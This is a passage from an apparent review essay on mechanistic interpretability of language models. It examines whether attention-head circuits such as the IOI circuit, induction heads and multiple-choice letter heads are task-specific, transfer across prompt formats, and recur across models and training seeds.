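An explanation of IOI in terms of name movers and S-inhibition heads does not imply that the MLP blocks are specific to IOI. Li and Subramani's component experiment removes attention heads and MLP blocks together, and the MLP blocks could account for most of the damage.

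The Gemma models show the problem most clearly. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a single-prompt circuit has 24 components. When all 24 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 22 of them, an overlap of 85% or more, so the circuits can barely differ from one task to another.

Most of the selected components in the Llama and Qwen models were heads, so the finding is not only about MLP blocks. But every EAP-IG consensus circuit, in all five models, also contained more than half of the model's MLP blocks. A model that lost that many MLP blocks would probably fail at most things, whether or not it also lost heads. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contained all 28 blocks, which left none for the matched random control to use. The result counts strongly against calling a whole component circuit "the IOI mechanism". Testing the heads would require ablating only the heads in each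 circuit and repeating the comparison across tasks.

Bair and colleagues came close to this experiment. They ablated random subsets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads + error

with a regression that sets most of the effects to zero. The method needs only 100 to 400 measurements, even in a model with 1,024 heads. It assumes that effects add up, which backup heads can violate, but some of the subsets remove a head together with its backup and so give both some credit.

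They then zeroed the five heads whose removal did the most harm. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 23 to 61 points, while the average on four general tests fell by at most 1.3. The heads they found for programming, rhyming and swearing were also fairly specific, though the size of the effect varied widely. Heads they identified on the word problems also mattered for bare arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, accounted for most of the drop, and earlier work had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

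Small sets of heads can be specific to a task. Removing them does little harm to other tasks, partly because Bair and colleagues first took the universal heads off their lists. The choice of comparison tasks also matters. In two smaller Llama models, they found heads whose removal reduced accuracy to chance both on tests of hazardous knowledge and on a test of general knowledge. All of these tests use multiple-choice questions, and other language tests were unaffected, so the heads seem to serve the question format. They would have looked specific to hazardous knowledge if the only comparison had been with those other language tests.

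Larger sets of heads may be less specific to one task. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the heads of four video transformers by their importance for recognising actions. Removing the top quarter also substantially reduced accuracy on other video tasks. The experiment removed no MLP blocks, so heads alone can produce the pattern that Li and Subramani found, at least in video models rather than language models.

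### A shared algorithm or shared infrastructure

Overlap between circuits can also be useful, because if a model uses the same few operations for many tasks, an explanation of one task helps to explain the others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue for this view in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, using two tasks in GPT-2 medium. One is IOI. In the other, the prompt lists three objects of different colours and the model must give the colour of one of them.

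They traced both circuits by path patching between heads. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Two random sets of the same sizes from this model's 384 heads would share about two. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word (the name "John", or the object in the question), and mover heads copy the answer to the output. Between these steps, S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name in IOI, while three "content gatherer" heads direct them to the object in the question in the colour task.

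GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads were active but had no useful signal. When they forced three of these heads and a negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors.

The rise is less impressive than it sounds, since the researchers had given the model information about which colours were wrong. Forcing only the negative head, which directly lowers the logits of those colours, brought accuracy to 78.1%. The change in the mover heads is better evidence, because it shows that a signal the circuit normally uses for names also worked for colours. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

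Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't establish whether two tasks share components because they share an algorithm or because every task needs those components. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this by comparing the IOI and colour circuits with the circuit for the greater-than task. Only 3 of the 18 greater-than components were in the IOI circuit, and 4 were in the colour circuit. For naming the capital of a country, 4 of 16 components were in both. But about half of the components in the greater-than and capitals circuits are MLP blocks, which the comparison between IOI and colour left out. Among heads alone, the overlaps are 3 of 9 and 4 of 9 for greater-than, and 4 of 7 for capitals. The colour circuit still has a larger overlap with IOI, at 25 of its 28 heads, but the difference is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

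Two tasks can also share an algorithm without sharing their most important heads. In GPT-2 XL, none of the ten most important heads for IOI was among the top ten for the colour task. Five of the IOI heads nevertheless played the same role in both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover, which a count of the heads common to both lists would not show.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) asked whether circuits can be combined. They trained a model with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, for example by reversing them or writing them twice, and found a circuit of individual activations for each operation. The circuit for "repeat" solved 90% of copying problems, but the circuit for "copy" solved no repeating problems. This fits the idea that repeating uses copying and adds something to it.

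They then merged pairs of circuits. The "repeat" and "reverse" circuits scored 6% and 0% separately on "echo", which writes the string and then its last symbol again, but 78% when merged. Merging "swap" and "reverse" gave 33% on "shift", against 7% and 0% separately. However, accuracy on "reverse" fell from 96% to 10% in the first merger. The full model could already do all of these tasks, so a merged circuit might do better on one of them simply because it is larger and includes more of what that task needs. To be good evidence of separate modules, the merged circuit should do better than "repeat" combined with an equal number of randomly chosen activations. The units here are also much smaller than heads, and the model was trained only on string editing, so the result at most indicates that such modules can exist.

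Running one task's circuit on another task is a more direct test than measuring overlap. Hanna and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other…") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country shared 58% of their components. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. Two versions of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 64%, and each circuit worked well on the other's task. Moderate overlap therefore doesn't show that either circuit can perform the other's task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out a weakness in the cross-task test: a circuit may score well on another task because it omits parts that work against that task.

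Comparing connections can show that a circuit is specific to an ability even when other tasks use many of the same components. In Hanna and colleagues' data, the components of even unrelated tasks overlapped by about 25%, but their connections often overlapped by only 5% to 15%. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared connections in five larger models. Circuits for calculation were similar whether the sum was in digits or in words, but differed from circuits for merely spelling out the same sum. Grammar tasks used largely separate circuits.

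These experiments suggest what would distinguish a shared algorithm from shared infrastructure:

| Test | Shared algorithm | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the shared heads | tasks that use the operation fail, others survive | nearly all tasks fail |
| Compare with unrelated tasks | few of the heads recur | most of the heads recur |
| Redirect a head's attention | the answer changes as the account predicts | no predictable change in the answer, or general damage |

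Merullo and colleagues have fairly good evidence on the last test and mixed evidence on the second. They did not run the first, which would mean ablating the 25 shared heads and testing GPT-2 medium on tasks that involve no copying from the prompt. If the model still performed well on those tasks, "IOI heads" would still be the wrong name, but "heads for choosing among words in the prompt" might be right.

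## From one prompt format to the wider task

The fourth premise is that an explanation still holds when the inputs change. Classification tasks are poor tests of this because the features that make them convenient also exclude most kinds of input change.

### What a narrow classification task leaves out

In the invented film-review example, every prompt follows the template "Review: The film was wonderful. Sentiment:", so the adjective always comes just before the full stop. A head that attends to whatever precedes a full stop would therefore look the same as a head that attends to words of praise or blame. Because the set of labels is closed, it is also unclear what a head that makes "positive" more likely is doing. It might represent a favourable judgement that would also make "good" or "recommended" more likely, or it might promote only that one word.

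The logit difference depends only on the logits for "positive" and "negative". If ablating a head made "the" the most likely next word but kept "positive" 3.0 ahead of "negative", the head would still score zero. The prompts are also usually ones that the model gets right, so the explanation may be of little use for understanding the model's mistakes.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The closest study of a classification task is Lieberum and colleagues' work on Chinchilla. They used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from school biology to accounting, and kept six topics on which the model did particularly well. Each prompt lists four options labelled (A) to (D) and ends with an open bracket, so the next token should be a letter. They wanted to know how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter.

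Only the largest of three Chinchilla models can do this. The accuracies below are for the whole benchmark with five worked examples in the prompt, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model seems to store some answers that it cannot match to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues tested this with questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches the string "concent". The two smaller models still did no better than chance. Their average loss (the negative log-probability of the right letter) was about 1.39, the same as for an even guess among four letters, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not to pick the right one.

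The scoring method gives zero to any component that raises all four letters equally, so it leaves out the part of the task that the small models can do. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components while exploring and set them aside. The 45 components they kept therefore explain only the choice among A, B, C and D. The evidence for that choice is good, because copying all 45 outputs from one question into another with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on the first question.

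Some of the 45 components are specific to particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads loosely by where they attend. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer, "uniform" heads to all four labels, and "single letter" heads mostly to one fixed label regardless of the answer. "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen what is already there. Most of the 13 MLP blocks help with only one or two particular letters. A head that always attends to "B" can't choose an answer by itself, but several such heads together might.

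The correct letter heads are the best candidates for a general method. Such a head compares a query q at the last position with a key k at each label. Lieberum and colleagues split both vectors into an average over the dataset (q̄ and k̄) and a part specific to the prompt (q′ and k′):

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

The first two terms are the same for every label, so only the last two can favour one label over another, and in practice only q′ · k′ did. The heads worked as well as before when restricted to the three directions in which q′ and k′ varied most. In those three dimensions, the keys of the four labels lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the matching corner.

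Three is also the number to expect from a task with four labels, because four points centred on their average can't span more than three dimensions. The compression therefore does not show that the heads use a simple or general feature. They might represent "second item in a list" or "the letter B", and with the labels A to D the second item is always B. Lieberum and colleagues separated the two by changing the prompts:

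| Change | Result with the three-dimensional version |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between options | no significant difference |
| Introductory line removed | no significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | the heads seem to contribute nothing |

The results with random letters suggest that the heads represent both position in the list and the particular letters. Keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, so they matched less strongly. The test with numbers is harder to interpret because the full model also did badly on those prompts. Lieberum and colleagues also had to reword the end of the prompt to suit how the model splits text into tokens. Still, someone who took "attend to the label of the nth option" as a description of Chinchilla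 would have expected the model to handle numbered options.

Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same components on the questions about matching strings, so the account extends beyond exam questions. They limit their claims about what the heads do to the kind of prompt they tested, and have no evidence about what they do in ordinary text. Later work on multiple choice supports the account in outline. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also attributes the choice of answer symbol to a sparse set of heads, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a later proposal that models find the answer's position in the list and then look up its symbol.

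### The IOI circuit when both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on prompts that repeat both names. Nainani and colleagues tested both the model and the original circuit on such prompts, for which the three-step algorithm gives no answer. They added "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so that both names occur twice. In another version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind.

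| Times "Mary" appears in the prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each repetition, while the circuit's stays strong. The circuit therefore becomes a steadily worse explanation of the model, even though it generalises almost perfectly when judged by accuracy. In the last row, it favours the right name more than two and a half times as strongly as the model does.

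The cause is the mean ablation used to run the circuit alone, which also removes paths from input tokens if those paths are outside the circuit. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit has paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The duplicate-token and induction heads signal only "John", the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the circuit scores "Mary" above "John". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject.

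The difference between the full model and the circuit appears in individual heads. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The same shift appears earlier, in duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to "John" in both the full model and the circuit, which may be why the full model still prefers "Mary" when both names occur twice, with a logit difference that corresponds to odds of about 89 to 11.

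To explain the full model, Nainani and colleagues put back the missing paths from the repeated "Mary". This added 10 edges to the original 110 for the prompts with two occurrences and 20 for those with three. The enlarged circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.765 and 0.778. They contain the same 26 heads as the original circuit, and their edges overlap with its edges by 92% and 85%. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

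The overlap percentages are weak evidence that the original circuit carries over to the new prompts, because the new circuits started from the old one and could only gain edges. With 10 edges added to 110, the overlap has to be 110/120, or 92%. Repeating the path patching on the new prompts gives better evidence. The original name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover.

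So the heads and their roles carry over to these prompts, but the three-step algorithm and the original set of edges do not. Among other things, the algorithm omits the order of the names. With both names repeated, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when "Mary" comes first in the prompt and 1.20 when "John" does. Previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, which may help determine the name that later heads suppress.

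### How often a circuit carries over

Replacing the content words in IOI prompts hardly changed the effect of restoring head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that restoring the head raised the logit difference by 1.07 with the new words, compared with 1.02 on the original wording. The order of the names matters more. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, and those from GPT-2 small fell into two clearly distinct groups according to which name came first.

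Rai and colleagues measured the problem more widely, using 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or single letters). In GPT-2 small and two models with seven or eight billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then ran that circuit on related variants. One of the tasks was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. Another was sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated pattern.

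| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred both ways. Even small differences between prompts can cause transfer to fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

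The headline figure of 43 pairs out of 136 makes transfer look rarer than it is. If each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. The total also mostly describes entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. The test has faults that could make transfer look either rarer or more common than it is. It allows for noise in the choice of test prompts but not in the search for the circuit, so an unstable search could produce some of the failures. It also counts only a shortfall in faithfulness as failure. By that rule, the original IOI circuit would transfer to prompts with a repeated "Mary", because its score of 1.285 is not a shortfall.

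Pooling many templates into one dataset doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher who doesn't know that the data contains different tasks can mistake their separate mechanisms for one faithful circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, which shows that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms. Yet the circuit found on the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit.

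In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue from similar results that a circuit covering a whole task may be out of reach, because people can phrase the task in endlessly many ways. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement, where "The books on the table" calls for a plural verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Different templates also led to different circuits for IOI and the year task.

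*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which also studies agreement, reports more encouraging results. Copying the activity of one agreement circuit from a sentence in one template to a sentence in another controlled the verb about as well as copying within a template. However, activity from the simplest template did not transfer well to the others, and inserting an adverb before the verb broke the effect. The circuit also worked on natural sentences and on 36 pairs of verb forms that had not been used to find it.

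Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared which edges rank highest on single prompts, whereas the agreement study tested whether one set of components can control the answer across templates. The edges can change a good deal while many of the components stay the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate pieces of text, found that rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new data did. Renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap in edges by a further 10 to 25 percentage points, but the overlap in components stayed above 45% throughout. Intervening across templates is the more relevant test for someone who wants to control a model's answers.

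When a circuit fails to carry over and the model also fails, the explanation can still be informative because it correctly identifies a limit of the model's ability. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that models that do not engage their circuit for sums in digits when given a sum in words almost always get it wrong. Engaging the circuit does not guarantee a right answer. Chinchilla's trouble with numbered options may be another example, since Lieberum and colleagues noticed that the "correct letter" heads put almost no attention on the numbers.

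### Heads that are right about one answer

A narrow task can make a head look more capable than it is, as happens with closing brackets in code. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing brackets. The models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so there are four sub-tasks, one for each possible answer. All seven models got one and two brackets right every time. Most did badly on three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

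For each head, the researchers checked which of the four tokens its direct output raised most. They counted the head as accurate on a sub-task if that token was correct at least 70% of the time.

| Model | Heads | Accurate on one sub-task | On two | On three | On all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
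| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7B | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 169 heads that were accurate on at least one sub-task, 145 were accurate on only one. Such a head may not be counting brackets at all. If it promoted the three-bracket token on every prompt, it would score 100% on that sub-task and 0% on the others, much like Chinchilla's single letter heads. Tests using only lines that need three brackets could not distinguish it from a head that counts. The exception is head 30.0 in CodeLlama, which was right almost 100% of the time on all four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%.

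Rai, Moran and colleagues infer that the models fail because unreliable heads outweigh reliable ones. To test this, they ranked heads by how many sub-tasks they handled and how reliably they promoted the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. In the smaller models, ranking heads by activation patching worked much less well. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4% when they also strengthened five heads that patching had identified as important at earlier positions.

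These gains are less general than they look because the test prompts reused the templates from the prompts for choosing the heads, changing only the numbers. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, strengthening 20 heads left CodeLlama and Pythia within a percentage point of their original scores and raised Llama2 from 11.6% to 17.1%. The method did help with arithmetic, raising Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7%.

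### Explanations that depend on the dataset

Inferring a component's role from the examples that activate it most can go wrong in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were all questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Each dataset alone would have supported a different, confident label for the neuron.

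Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. For random directions in the layer's activity, the annotators both found a pattern in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together within a region tend to share a topic, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. They did find some directions along which the frequency of certain common words rose or fell steadily in all four datasets, so a consistent meaning is possible. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

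This method is weaker than patching, because it never tests whether a neuron affects the output. But causal tests on a simplified model can also depend on the data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined the kind of compression that Lieberum and colleagues applied to the correct letter heads. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then tested whether the models could close a bracket opened at least ten positions earlier. The models did so almost perfectly, even in strings with structures absent from the training data.

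Friedman and colleagues then compressed the keys and queries of the second layer's only head to four dimensions. On familiar structures, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which still got them right. Someone who took the four dimensions as the explanation would have underestimated how well the model generalises. A different simplification, which put all of the head's attention on its top-scoring token, was accurate on new structures but would have led to an overestimate on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better than the original.

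They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict Java code. When they compressed one head, apparently an induction head, the model's agreement with the original model on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, and deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap.

These compressions keep the directions that vary most in the data used to choose them. They can lose a feature that varies little in those data, even if the model relies on it elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues chose their three dimensions using questions labelled A to D, so it is not surprising that they worked less well for other letters. More varied data would help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the compression might still miss important features that are only weakly represented.

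### Whether a toy model would teach as much

If an explanation covers only one narrow kind of prompt, a researcher might do just as well to train a small model on those prompts alone and explain that model. That model would have far more capacity than it needed, so its components might each do one job, and the researcher could study it on everything it was trained to do. But GPT-2 small learned from a broad range of web text, in which sentences like the IOI prompts are rare. It probably stores many features in overlapping directions (superposition). A narrow set of prompts activates few of these features, so an explanation that fits every prompt in the set may still be misleading about what a head mainly does.

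People often want to know about a particular model, and a toy model could not show why GPT-2 small becomes less sure of "Mary" when both names are repeated. A model trained only on IOI would also lack some of what researchers found in GPT-2, because its training would discourage negative heads such as 10.7. But McDougall and colleagues worked out what 10.7 does from web text, not from IOI prompts, so the example also supports the complaint about staying on one narrow task.

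Friedman and colleagues found that simplified accounts of even toy bracket models failed on new bracket structures. They also cite earlier work in which small networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic learned qualitatively different algorithms. A toy model that solves IOI would therefore show one way of doing the task, which may not be GPT-2's. Experiments on GPT-2 itself can settle whether it works the same way. They also let researchers study the same heads on other text, but a study that tests only prompts from its template loses this advantage.

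## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

The fifth premise is that an explanation found in one model also holds in others. This can't mean that heads with the same number do the same job, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.2 in GPT-2 small would not change the model's answers. The layer number does matter, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written.

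A claim about several models therefore needs another way to match their parts. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains are identical. They match cells by gene expression, connections, function and timing. Trott proposes five comparable "axes of correspondence" for matching the parts of language models.

### Induction heads on the five axes

Each axis gives a different form of claim. Researchers have now looked at induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, on all five.

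| Axis | A claim of this form | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Every model tested has heads that do this job | strong, in models of many sizes |
| Position | They sit at about the same relative depth | fair: usually the early to middle layers |
| Development | They appear after about the same amount of training text | fair: similar points early in training |
| Relation | They depend on previous-token heads in an earlier layer | strong, but partly true by definition |
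| Configuration | Their weights have a common structure | partial |

Trott's minimum standard for a shared mechanism is similar function. The test in the follow-up essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025) is whether knocking out the circuit in each model changes behaviour in a similar way. On position, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads generally appear in early-middle layers. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. On development, Trott cites studies in which several kinds of specialised circuit began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training.

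An induction head relies on a previous-token head by definition, so finding a previous-token head upstream in every model is only weak relational evidence that the models share a mechanism. A claim that the two heads are always in neighbouring layers would be more useful because it could more easily be false.

Configuration is the hardest axis to test, because raw weights aren't comparable between models. Rotating a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every match between them unchanged, so very different weights can produce the same head. In the essay, Trott reported knowing of no work on this axis for induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) addresses it for a two-layer toy transformer. The paper proves that, in a simplified version whose weights all start at zero, training can change the weights in only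 19 independent ways, however large the model. In the experiments, only three of the 19 became important, and those three together make an induction head. But starting at zero removes the random differences between training runs, so the proof can't show whether models with different starting weights arrive at the same structure.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested trained language models. The models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Let G(Δ) be the matrix that determines how strongly a head attends between two positions Δ tokens apart, given the vectors there. Bento's score is

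ρ = average of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖², over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The score ρ measures how much a head's attention can depend on distance as opposed to content, and it doesn't change when the same head is rewritten with different weights. Induction heads look for matching content at any distance, so they should score low. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and a measure of induction was between −0.55 and −0.74. The score is better for ruling out induction heads than for finding them. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads all fell in the lowest 30% of scores, but that group contains about 300 heads.

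Trott offers a reason to expect induction heads to generalise well. They act on sequences of tokens, which are the model's actual input, and this clearly helps predict the next token. IOI is a category that researchers applied to the model, so by this standard the induction heads in the IOI circuit are more likely to generalise than the circuit as a whole.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To try out two of the axes, Trott chose an even simpler kind of head, the previous-token head. The experiment used the Pythia models, a suite released for research with copies saved during training. It covered four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine random seeds of each. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Trott ran every model at 16 points in its training on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and scored each head on each sentence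 by

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 to n

where n is the number of tokens and A(i, i−1) is the attention from token i to the one before it. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the preceding token on average.

The highest score in each model began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance. The trajectories of two models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

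The heads' position was less regular. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers, but agreement was low overall. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not.

The experiment dates the onset only roughly, because Pythia's saved checkpoints are sparse around it (after step 512 the next is step 1,000). All the models also trained on the same text with the same number of tokens per step, which might partly explain why they share an onset date. Tracking the highest score in a model shows that it has at least one such head, but not how many.

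A more basic limit is that R(h) measures where a head attends, not what the head causes. Trott states that such evidence is necessary but not sufficient to establish a head's function.

### How much seeds differ

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared whole sets of heads between seeds. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model from scratch, using 50 seeds for most kinds and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, judging by attention patterns over 100 prompts, and averaged the similarities. In a typical eight-layer model the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable.

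Heads with a similarity of 0.70 are probably less alike than that number suggests. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and picking the best of several candidates raises it further. But when Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth. This is more encouraging for the positional axis than Trott's result, though the two are compatible if a function tends to appear within a layer or so of the same depth in each model.

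Bali and colleagues also found that switching to AdamW made heads clearly more stable across seeds in the deeper models and left predictive performance nearly unchanged. AdamW is an optimiser that applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) separately from the gradient updates. They report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity measure for it, so the size of that gap is hard to judge.

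These comparisons, like Trott's, rely on attention patterns. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran a causal test on ten runs of Pythia-160M, the original and nine further seeds. They took pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and copied the outputs of chosen heads at the last token from the first prompt into the second. A set of heads is sufficient if this copying makes the model prefer the first prompt's answer on more than 90% of pairs.

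All ten runs chose the right name on 91% to 99% of prompts, but they differed in how many heads were enough. Two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the last run, no two heads were enough, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, which separates a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs from one that succeeds on 89%, even though the two are nearly the same. The best single head's success rate doesn't depend on the threshold, and it ranged from 99.4% of pairs in one run to 23.6% in another.

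Variation of this size isn't inevitable. He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ only in seed, and in each, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. GPT-2 small needed three heads, but it had different training data. Variation also occurs within a single training run. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A mechanism can apparently spread over more heads during training without much change in what the model can do.

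The test counts heads but doesn't identify what they do. Name movers and S-inhibition heads both write at the last token, so a sufficient set could contain either. The ten runs might all follow the steps that Wang and colleagues described and differ only in how many heads carry them out. Most of these runs support the claim that a few late heads carry the answer, but not the more specific claim that three heads do.

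Researchers knew before circuit studies that models with equal accuracy could solve a task differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the final classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples varied, which is less than a new seed usually changes. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had apparently learned to predict implication whenever the two sentences used the same words.

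This experiment measured behaviour, not mechanisms, but it is linked to the configurational axis. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that generalised well and those that relied on matching words lay in separate regions of weight space, with worse-performing weights between them.

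### Which models one model stands for

A claim about other models needs a reference class, meaning the population that the studied model is supposed to represent. Trott describes a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, each of which can vary. "GPT-2 small with other seeds", "GPT-style models trained on English web text" and "language models" are very different populations, and researchers who study circuits seldom state which one they mean.

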